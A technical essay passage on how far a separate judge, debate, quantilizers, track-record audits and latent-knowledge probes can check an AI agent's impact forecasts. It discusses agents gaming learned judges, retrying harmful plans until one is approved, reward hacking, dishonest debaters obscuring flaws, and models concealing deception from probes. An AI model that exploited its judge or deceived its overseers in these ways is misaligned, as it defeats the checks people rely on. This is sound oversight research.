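Suppose an agent chooses the plan it scores as having the lowest impact, and a separate judge then scores only that plan. Both make normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Given the agent's error on a plan, the judge's expected error is ρ times that error. With 100 plans, the agent underestimates the impact of its choice by 2.51σ on average, so the judge underestimates it by 2.0σ if ρ is 0.8 and by 0.5σ if ρ is 0.2.

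A judge's independence from the agent can therefore matter more than its accuracy. If a judge's errors have a spread of 2σ, twice that of the agent's, but a correlation of only 0.2 with the agent's errors, it underestimates the chosen plan's impact by 1.0σ. That is half as much as a judge that is as accurate as the agent but shares most of its mistakes.

This comparison uses averages, which don't show how widely a noisy judge's individual scores scatter. The noisy judge underrates the chosen plan by more than 3σ about 15% of the time, compared with about 8% for the accurate judge with ρ = 0.8. A company that mainly fears rare, very large misjudgments might reasonably prefer the accurate judge.

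All of this is lost if the agent uses the judge's scores to choose its plan. The search then favours plans whose impact the judge underestimates, and the underestimate returns to 2.51σ whatever ρ is. An impact penalty normally creates this problem because the objective U = u − μR contains the judge's score, so an agent that maximises U searches for plans that the judge rates as harmless. Using a separate predictor inside the penalty has the same problem. To avoid it, the company would have to use the predictor only to check plans that the agent has already chosen by other scores.

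A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still approve a harmful plan if the agent keeps proposing them. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of harmful plans, and the agent responds to each refusal by proposing another harmful plan. If the errors are independent, the agent has a better than even chance of getting one approved within 14 attempts. Training can have the same effect without deliberate retries, since an agent that earns reward whenever the judge approves will learn to propose whatever gets approved.

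### How alike the errors of language models are

Measurements suggest that buying the judge and the agent from different developers does less to make their errors differ than a company would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

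Two models from the same company agreed more often, and so did two accurate models from different companies. This makes it harder to choose a judge, because a more accurate judge tends to make errors more like the agent's.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to scoring a plan. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Putting that into the formula gives an underestimate of 1.6σ for 100 plans, so the separate judge would remove only about a third of the selection effect. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against human ratings, and any oddity in a human rating counts as an error for both models.

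In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.77, and it barely changed when he left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

Spiro's 0.77 is not the ρ in the formula, because shared luck accounts for an unknown part of it. He calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, two perfect forecasters both record an error of −0.7, and over many uncertain questions their errors would correlate perfectly even though neither had made a mistake. All three models did overestimate the chance of "yes" on average, which luck is less likely to explain.

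Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show the effect on judging more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine language models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After they controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, similarity to the judge still correlated with higher marks, at 0.35 to 0.65. They too found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

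None of these experiments tested forecasts of side effects, and their models are at least a generation old. But they are all evidence against treating a second language model as an independent opinion. A judge gets more independence from a different source of information, such as an access log or a trial deletion on a copy of the server. These sources have faults too, but the faults have little to do with the data the two models were trained on.

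### What happens when a system searches against a learned judge

The longest series of experiments on this question uses reward models, which are networks that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then use the scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the model. Reward models judge quality instead of impact, but in both cases the search is for high scores from a fallible judge.

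Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Then they searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, either by taking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

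The small model's score kept rising as the search went on. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted it with

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selection has moved the answers from those the language model would normally give. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. By this formula the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the search has lost everything it gained. They fitted the curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

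Noise alone can't produce the fall, because if the judge's score were the truth plus independent normal errors, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, as in the example with impacts around 5. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to unfamiliar answers, which mislead a reward model much as hidden consequences mislead a judge of impact. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and a strong search then finds answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

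Their results are less discouraging about a weak judge facing a strong agent. They tested a reward model with 12 million parameters against language models 100 and 500 times its size, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger language model exploited the judge no more than the smaller one did. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A larger or better-trained judge withstood more search. In this experiment, then, the amount of exploitation depended on the judge's quality and the amount of search, and hardly at all on how much larger the agent was than the judge.

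That is evidence against the parity claim, but it comes from only two sizes of language model, and neither could work out the judge's errors and aim for them. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might one day manipulate the judge on purpose, and warn that their curves may then no longer hold.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Removing the separate judge therefore doesn't remove the problem, which counts against having an agent score itself.

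Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a judge can support if it has learned from M comparisons between answers. They treat the search as picking from a list of normally distributed values, much like the calculation at the start of this section. If K is the divergence that the designer allows and σ is now the spread of true quality, they prove that the true gain can't exceed

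σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of known answers that are relevant to a given question. Searching harder helps only until K reaches about log(pM). After that, the search has used up what the judge learned from its data, and going on risks making the answers worse.

The experiments testing this used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest judge, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The gain grows very slowly with more data, since increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

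For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the theory allows the number of plans an agent compares to grow at most about in proportion to the number of examples its judge has learned from. This requirement depends on how widely the agent searches and how many correct verdicts the judge has seen, and it doesn't require the judge to predict as well as the agent. Correct verdicts on impact are hard to get, however. The experimenters could get theirs from the gold model, but a company learns the true impact of a deletion only when something fails, if it learns it at all.

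There is much less evidence on planners that search through a learned world model, which are the closer analogy to an impact judge. The failure Madapathi reports outside the training range is one example. However, his planner compared only six actions at a time, so most of the damage came from the predictor's inaccuracy on unfamiliar actions and little from the number of actions searched.

### Searching less

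If search is part of the problem, a designer can limit the search instead of improving the judge. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes. Under conditions they consider natural, the agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

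Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software would struggle to get a change accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a blackout. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also provably avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The theorem is only as convincing as its conditions, one of which is that the objective carries no information about the environment beyond what people's preferences already contain. A judge that keeps learning about the company's server doesn't obviously meet that condition.

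A quantilizer limits an agent's search in a precise way. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a distribution γ over plans, such as the plans that human administrators use to free disk space, weighted by how often the administrators use each one. The agent ranks these plans by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to γ.

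This sets an upper limit on the expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. Let c(a) be the harm caused by plan a, which may be unknown but is never negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a.

1. The quantilizer samples from a group of plans with total probability q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every plan.
2. Since c(a) is never negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
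3. Adding this up over all plans gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

If administrators' plans cause an average harm of 0.001 and q is 0.05, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. For example, suppose 10 of 10,000 equally likely plans destroy production data, each causing a harm of 1. In the worst case, all 10 are among the best 5%, or 500 plans, and the agent picks one of them with a probability of 10/500, or 2%. An agent that always took the top plan might pick a destructive one every time.

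Choosing at random from the 5% of plans that the judge scores best also caps the selection effect. If all the plans have the same true impact and the judge's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the judge underestimates the chosen plan's impact by 2.06σ on average, however many plans the agent can think of.

Applying the bound doesn't require forecasting the impact of any single plan. The proof doesn't depend on the skill of the judge or the agent, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the claim that limiting impact requires matching the agent's foresight. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

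### Where a trusted distribution comes from

The bound depends on γ rather than on forecasts, so someone has to establish that the average cost under γ is low. A record of past plans can show this for frequent, visible harms. If 3,000 plans drawn from γ have caused no incident, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would. Checking what past plans did is much easier than predicting what a new one will do, although the record misses harms that take years to appear. Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in a million plans would also take far more than 3,000 cases.

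In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey gives a reason to trust human behaviour. People who write an objective may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This reason is weaker when a machine carries out a human plan in different circumstances. An administrator who deletes a file usually notices within minutes if something stops working, but an agent that copies the deletion may not check.

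Sampling from a distribution of ordinary human plans does help against the helper program that defeated attainable utility preservation. Administrators rarely start an autonomous program with full rights to the server and tell it to reject their instructions. If they do so once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most once in 50,000, whatever impact score the plan gets.

If an agent makes repeated decisions and quantilizes each one separately, the factor 1/q can apply again at every step, because a harmful sequence may need an unusual choice each time. With q = 0.05, the ceiling on expected harm after two steps is 400 times the average, so an average harm of 0.001 gives a ceiling of 0.4. At three steps the factor is 8,000 and the ceiling is too high to be useful. MIRI's summary says ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing a whole plan in a single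 draw keeps the factor at 20, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions, with an algorithm that computes the policy efficiently. The reference entry *Quantilization* still calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The inequality Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q also limits how often the quantilizer chooses good plans. Suppose an administrator would think of an excellent way to free disk space once in a million attempts. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer finds it at most 20 times in a million. For the quantilizer to find it reliably, the designer would have to reduce q to about one in a million, which would raise the ceiling on cost to a million times the average under γ. A quantilizer can therefore do somewhat better than people at tasks they already do fairly well, but its guarantee gives little protection on tasks that need plans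 people would almost never produce.

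## Whether people can check forecasts they could not make

A quantilizer's guarantee is most useful for plans that people might have come up with themselves. People may be unable to forecast the impact of more original plans, but they might still be able to check a forecast by the agent or another system, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

A thief may need 10,000 tries to find the combination to a safe with a four-digit lock, but anyone can check a proposed combination with one try. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, use the same contrast from computer science, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. In their everyday example, a person who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it succeeded.

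If impact scores were hard to produce but easy to check, people could leave the forecasting to the agent and check the results. Anyone who only had to verify the scores would then not need to predict as well as the agent does.

### Proving harm and proving its absence

Some claims about impact are easy to check. Suppose a critic says that deleting the archive will stop the billing run. The critic can point to the line of the billing program that opens the archive and to the schedule entry that starts the program every quarter. An administrator who would never have thought of billing can read both in a minute.

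The claim that deleting the archive will do no large harm is much harder to check, because it covers every program, every customer and every legal duty to keep records. Similarly, checking that a given combination opens the safe takes one try, but checking that no combination ending in 7 opens it takes 1,000.

In symbols, let H(a, h) = 1 if plan a causes harm h, and 0 otherwise. The two claims are

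- harm: H(a, h) = 1 for some h;
- no harm: H(a, h) = 0 for every h.

A low score under an impact penalty means that nothing large will follow from the plan. One example of a large effect would refute that claim, but no single example can prove it. People can therefore verify a reason for raising a score more easily than they can verify that a low score is right.

Proving that something is absent doesn't always take an exhaustive search. A locksmith who opens up the lock can read the combination off its wheels, and a company can similarly inspect systems it built. If the server's permissions allow only three programs to open the archive, an administrator can find out whether any program needs it by reading those three. Nobody can do this for the ways customers might react to an email.

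Even a short proof of harm is useless to someone who can't follow its steps. The 10th-century judge could have examined the compressor without understanding why it would cool the house.

### Debate as a way to find the harm

Irving and colleagues propose having a second AI system look for the flaw. The two systems argue in front of a person, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In a debate about impact, the agent would defend a low score, and a critic would earn reward by pointing out a harm the agent denies.

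Suppose the agent claims that nothing needs the archive, and the critic replies that the billing program reads it. The agent answers that the code that reads it belongs to an old version. The critic answers that the schedule still starts the old version every quarter. The administrator now only has to check the schedule to see whether it does.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they also prove what debate could achieve with perfect debaters. If the judge is any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe. A judge who checks a single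 system's answers without a debate can settle only questions in NP.

One of their examples shows why the judge needs to do so little work. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, says which one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

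In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice instead writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. To settle the result of a calculation with m elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the debaters and the judge must already agree on what the calculation is.

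Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, was given only a few pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the judge picked the right side 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge had less information than the debaters, which is a different handicap from being worse at predicting.

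### Why forecasts are harder to debate

The 2018 paper contains two warnings that matter more for forecasts than for sums or images. One is that the evidence shown to the judge has to be genuine. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. When the agent proposes a plan, nobody can show its outcome yet. A debate about impact therefore has to end in facts that the judge can check now, such as a line of code or an entry in a log.

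The other warning is that checking a forecast step by step can fail when chance is involved. If the world followed fixed rules, Alice and Bob could settle a forecast as they settle the count of primes, by repeatedly halving the period until their disagreement narrows to a single step. But if each step is partly random, a dishonest Alice can pick the outcomes that suit her. Suppose she describes 20 steps after which no harm has occurred, and each step had an 80% chance of going the way she says. Bob can't reject any single step as implausible, even though the whole sequence had only about a 1% chance of happening.

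Bob could respond with an equally plausible story that ends in disaster. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a fair forecast. They leave open how to design a natural debate about random processes, and most forecasts of impact are about such processes.

They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Debate therefore still requires the critic to match the agent, but the person judging them can be weaker than both. An equally strong critic is easy to get, since it can be a copy of the agent, but a copy will probably share the agent's blind spots. At PocketOS, a critic that made the same guess as the agent about the scope of the deletion would have had no objection.

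### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw so well that nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes identified in 2020 after it arose in experiments. The dishonest debater splits an easy question into many difficult ones. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and that one of the debater's claims must be wrong, but be unable to work out which.

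In their protocol, Bob, the estimator, can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither can locate the error, Bob can win by giving many of the claims low probabilities, because Alice can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

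They prove that an honest Alice can win if she has an argument whose parts she can establish and which is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. They also prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, with an effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.)

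Stability is a hard condition to meet for a claim that nothing will go wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily errors in the parts of an argument can overturn its conclusion, with a number ρ called fractional block sensitivity. In the paper's protocol, Alice loses at once if her argument's ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument. If her conclusion is false, he picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

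Their example is a conclusion that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the conclusion is false, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed, the probability that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Here ρ = 4, however many papers there are.

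If one false claim among the n is instead enough to overturn the conclusion, ρ = n. "This deletion will do no large harm" is a conclusion of this kind. Suppose 200 programs run on the server and Alice claims that none of them needs the archive. If exactly one does, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Bob must check 190 of the 200 programs to have a 95% chance of finding it, whereas 11 random checks are enough in the example with the papers.

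When claims have to be broken down further, each added level divides the guaranteed chance of catching a lie by ρ. In a debate with d levels, the chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so with two levels it is at least 1 in 16 when ρ = 4 and at least 1 in 40,000 when ρ = 200. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

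The theorem covers the case where Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. If he knows about the billing program, he can name it immediately. The black-box condition also doesn't rule out the locksmith's method. One search of all the code for the archive's file name can answer the question for many programs at once, because it uses the structure of the system instead of checking each program separately.

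When no such shortcut exists, these protocols err towards caution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol rejects a true conclusion if every argument for it that Alice can find is unstable. An impact judge that followed this rule would often refuse plan C, the deletion of an archive that nothing reads, because the agent can't prove that nothing reads it.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of these studies. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), one of the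 2024 studies found that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result, which is a reason not to let a capable agent defend its own impact score unopposed.

Those results probably overstate what debate adds. In many of the experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so debate may have helped by revealing passages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage. Its judges saw the whole problem and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. A critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and nobody had to defend a view they didn't hold. The gains below are relative to a judge who heard only from the system that proposed the answer, and are in percentage points of F1, averaged over right and wrong answers.

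| Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and the last two differences are within the noise. The second row is the most encouraging for oversight by a weaker judge, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but a critic made it considerably better at judging someone else's solutions.

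Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two pairings without a gain. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Even with debate, a judge may fall too far behind a system to oversee it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which debate did best of several oversight methods, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

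*VeRA* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. On average, the single judge wrongly accepted 24.7 answers per run and the debate system wrongly accepted 3.0. Of the answers the single judge accepted, 55.1% were correct, compared with 92.5% for the debate system. The debate system made up to 25 model calls per answer while the single judge made one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

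Both studies found that debate greatly reduces the acceptance of wrong answers, which is the dangerous error for a judge of impact. But they used problems in which one counterexample can prove an answer wrong, just as one mechanism can prove a harm. Confirming that an answer had no flaw was still difficult, and the debate system in *VeRA* still rejected more than a third of correct answers.

Human judges have more trouble. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser made no significant difference, with 51.3% right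 before and 48.8% after. When several people judged each debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Despite those gains, the judges were still unreliable, since guessing would give 50%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for oversight by humans but doubtful for oversight by weaker models. Elasky and colleagues' results are more favourable to weaker models, perhaps because their judges could test a critic's objection against the problem itself.

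A weak judge sometimes does better with a format that isn't adversarial. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. For one pair of advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges.

Training on the judge's verdicts puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with known answers, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training, and the model's best result closed 45% of a gap in performance. But the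 critic could also learn to exploit the judge unless the designers placed limits on the model and the critic.

No one in these experiments judged a forecast of side effects. The researchers needed questions with known answers, and people learn whether a forecast was right only later, if at all.

### Auditing forecasts by their track record

An auditor can check forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. Someone who knows no meteorology can record a forecaster's stated chances of rain and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Likewise, an auditor of impact scores wouldn't need to predict as well as the agent does.

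People usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

ForecastBench uses Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, to compare AI systems with people on questions about future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the 0.081 of superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. By extending the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. People could measure this gap, and could still do so if the models overtook them.

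Most ForecastBench questions are about future events in the world at large. An impact score compares two forecasts, and the outcome can test only one of them. If the agent deletes the archive, nobody learns whether billing would have failed anyway. If the judge predicts a 90% chance of failure and therefore blocks the deletion, that prediction goes untested.

Experiments can partly fill this gap. The company could have the agent do nothing on a randomly chosen tenth of occasions and compare the failure rates with and without the deletions. That would measure the average effect of many similar deletions, though not the effect of any particular one. It would not help with a plan the agent proposes only once, and nobody should carry out plans that look dangerous just to test the judge.

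The auditor has too little data on rare disasters. If a harm has a 1% chance of happening, a judge who knows this gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, and a judge who thinks it impossible gets a slightly worse 0.0100. Other scoring methods penalize the second judge more once the harm happens, but the auditor still has to wait for it. If a judge puts the chance at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it takes a little over 200 plans, on average, before the outcomes favour the true figure by 20 to 1. If the judge says one in a million when the truth is one in 100,000, it takes over 200,000.

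Delayed effects come too late to be useful. The billing run reveals a missing archive only at the end of the quarter, and harm to a company's reputation might take years to appear. By then the company may have replaced the agent or the judge several times, so the record would describe systems no longer in use.

Track records are most informative about frequent, quick and visible effects. A judge could earn an excellent record on those while being badly wrong about slow or rare ones. An auditor who sees only the record can't tell such a judge from one that forecasts both kinds well.

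### Lowering the penalty until the agent is useful

People also check by results when they lower the penalty weight μ in U = u − μR until the agent does something useful. Simple arithmetic shows how this could take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, as Armstrong and Levinstein fear.

Doing nothing scores 0, so a plan beats doing nothing when u − μR > 0, or

μ < u/R.

As μ falls, the agent first adopts the plan with the highest ratio of task value to impact, and that plan may have a large impact. In the original disk-space example, plan A (delete temporary files) has u = 6 and R = 1, a ratio of 6. Plan B (delete the archive that billing needs) has u = 9 and R = 8, a ratio of 1.125. The agent therefore starts with plan A when μ drops below 6 and switches to plan B only when μ drops below 3/7, or about 0.43, which leaves a wide safe range between the two values.

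Now suppose the temporary files are small, so that plan A has u = 1. Its ratio is then 1, which is lower than plan B's. As the designers reduce the weight μ, the agent does nothing until μ falls to 1.125 and then deletes the archive. No value of μ makes it choose plan A, even if the designers reduce μ in very small steps.

Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that u have an easily reached maximum can help here. If the company needs only the space the temporary files take up, u can be at most 1 for either plan. The ratio for plan B then falls to 1/8, and the agent chooses plan A at every weight between 0 and 1.

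Their more basic objection, which a maximum doesn't answer, is that there may be no safe range at all, because anything an AI visibly does may have a large impact. People might report and discuss the mere fact that it acted, and this could affect economic policy or later AI development. An agent that foresees such effects must either do nothing or accept a large impact.

They suggest explicitly allowing the wanted effect instead of lowering μ for every effect. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later its owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares worlds in which the AI is on with worlds in which the stock is chosen at random, and includes only those in which the owners announce a success. The AI can therefore make its owners rich without a penalty, but is still penalised for other differences between those worlds.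 The owners have to recognise success in hindsight, which is much easier than forecasting it. The AI still forecasts the other differences, so its owners have no independent check on those.

Another of their examples uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI computes its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each calculates that its impact will be low, but together they deflect the asteroid. This stops working if the AIs can move around and detect that both are on.

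Trial and error also fails if the designers can't tell when they have left the safe range, as Naiff and Goel warn. With the original disk-space numbers, suppose the company lowers μ from 1 to 0.4 to get more free space. The agent knows that plan B has an impact of 8, but plan B now scores 9 − 3.2 = 5.8 and plan A scores 5.6, so the agent deletes the archive. The administrators see more free space and no failures, conclude that the new weight is safe, and may lower it again before the quarter ends.

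In this case the agent's forecast contains the information the administrators need. Naiff and Goel connect the difficulty to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls doors and other machinery, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system uses a model to predict what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

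The video might look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may well represent the theft internally, since it has to work out what happens in the vault to predict the video. But people who see only the video can't tell the two cases apart.

The natural remedy is to train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training: one that translates the information in the predictive model into plain language, and one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and the training data can't include correct labels for those cases because the people who label them are misled too.

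On the company's server, the administrators' dashboard corresponds to the camera. After plan B, every light on the dashboard stays green until the end of the quarter. If the administrators ask whether the deletion did any harm, they get an answer that mentions the billing run from one reporter and an answer that everything is fine from the other.

A reliable translator would largely settle whether people can verify an impact score, because they could ask what the agent expects to happen and judge whether they want it, without forecasting anything themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of training one and found a possible failure for each. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so one that fails there might still work on real systems.

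Researchers have since tested less ambitious methods on real models. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" was in the question. They trained probes on questions without Bob, which the models answered truthfully. On questions with Bob, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' false answers and the truth. When those questions were also harder than any in the probe's training data, it closed 75%.

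The test with harder questions comes closest to what an impact judge needs, because people would train a probe on forecasts they can check and use it on forecasts they can't. But the researchers had deliberately made the models give false answers in response to a clear signal. A probe might work less well on a model that had learned to tell people what they expect to hear.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) looked for lies in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too unreliable for a robust defence. The probe would miss some lies from an agent that made thousands of attempts.

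A lie detector would catch an agent that knows about the billing run and denies it, but it would have missed the error at PocketOS if the agent there believed that the deletion affected only the test environment. Reading out a model's knowledge can give people the agent's forecast, but to find out whether the forecast is right, they need evidence from outside the agent, such as a log or a trial run.
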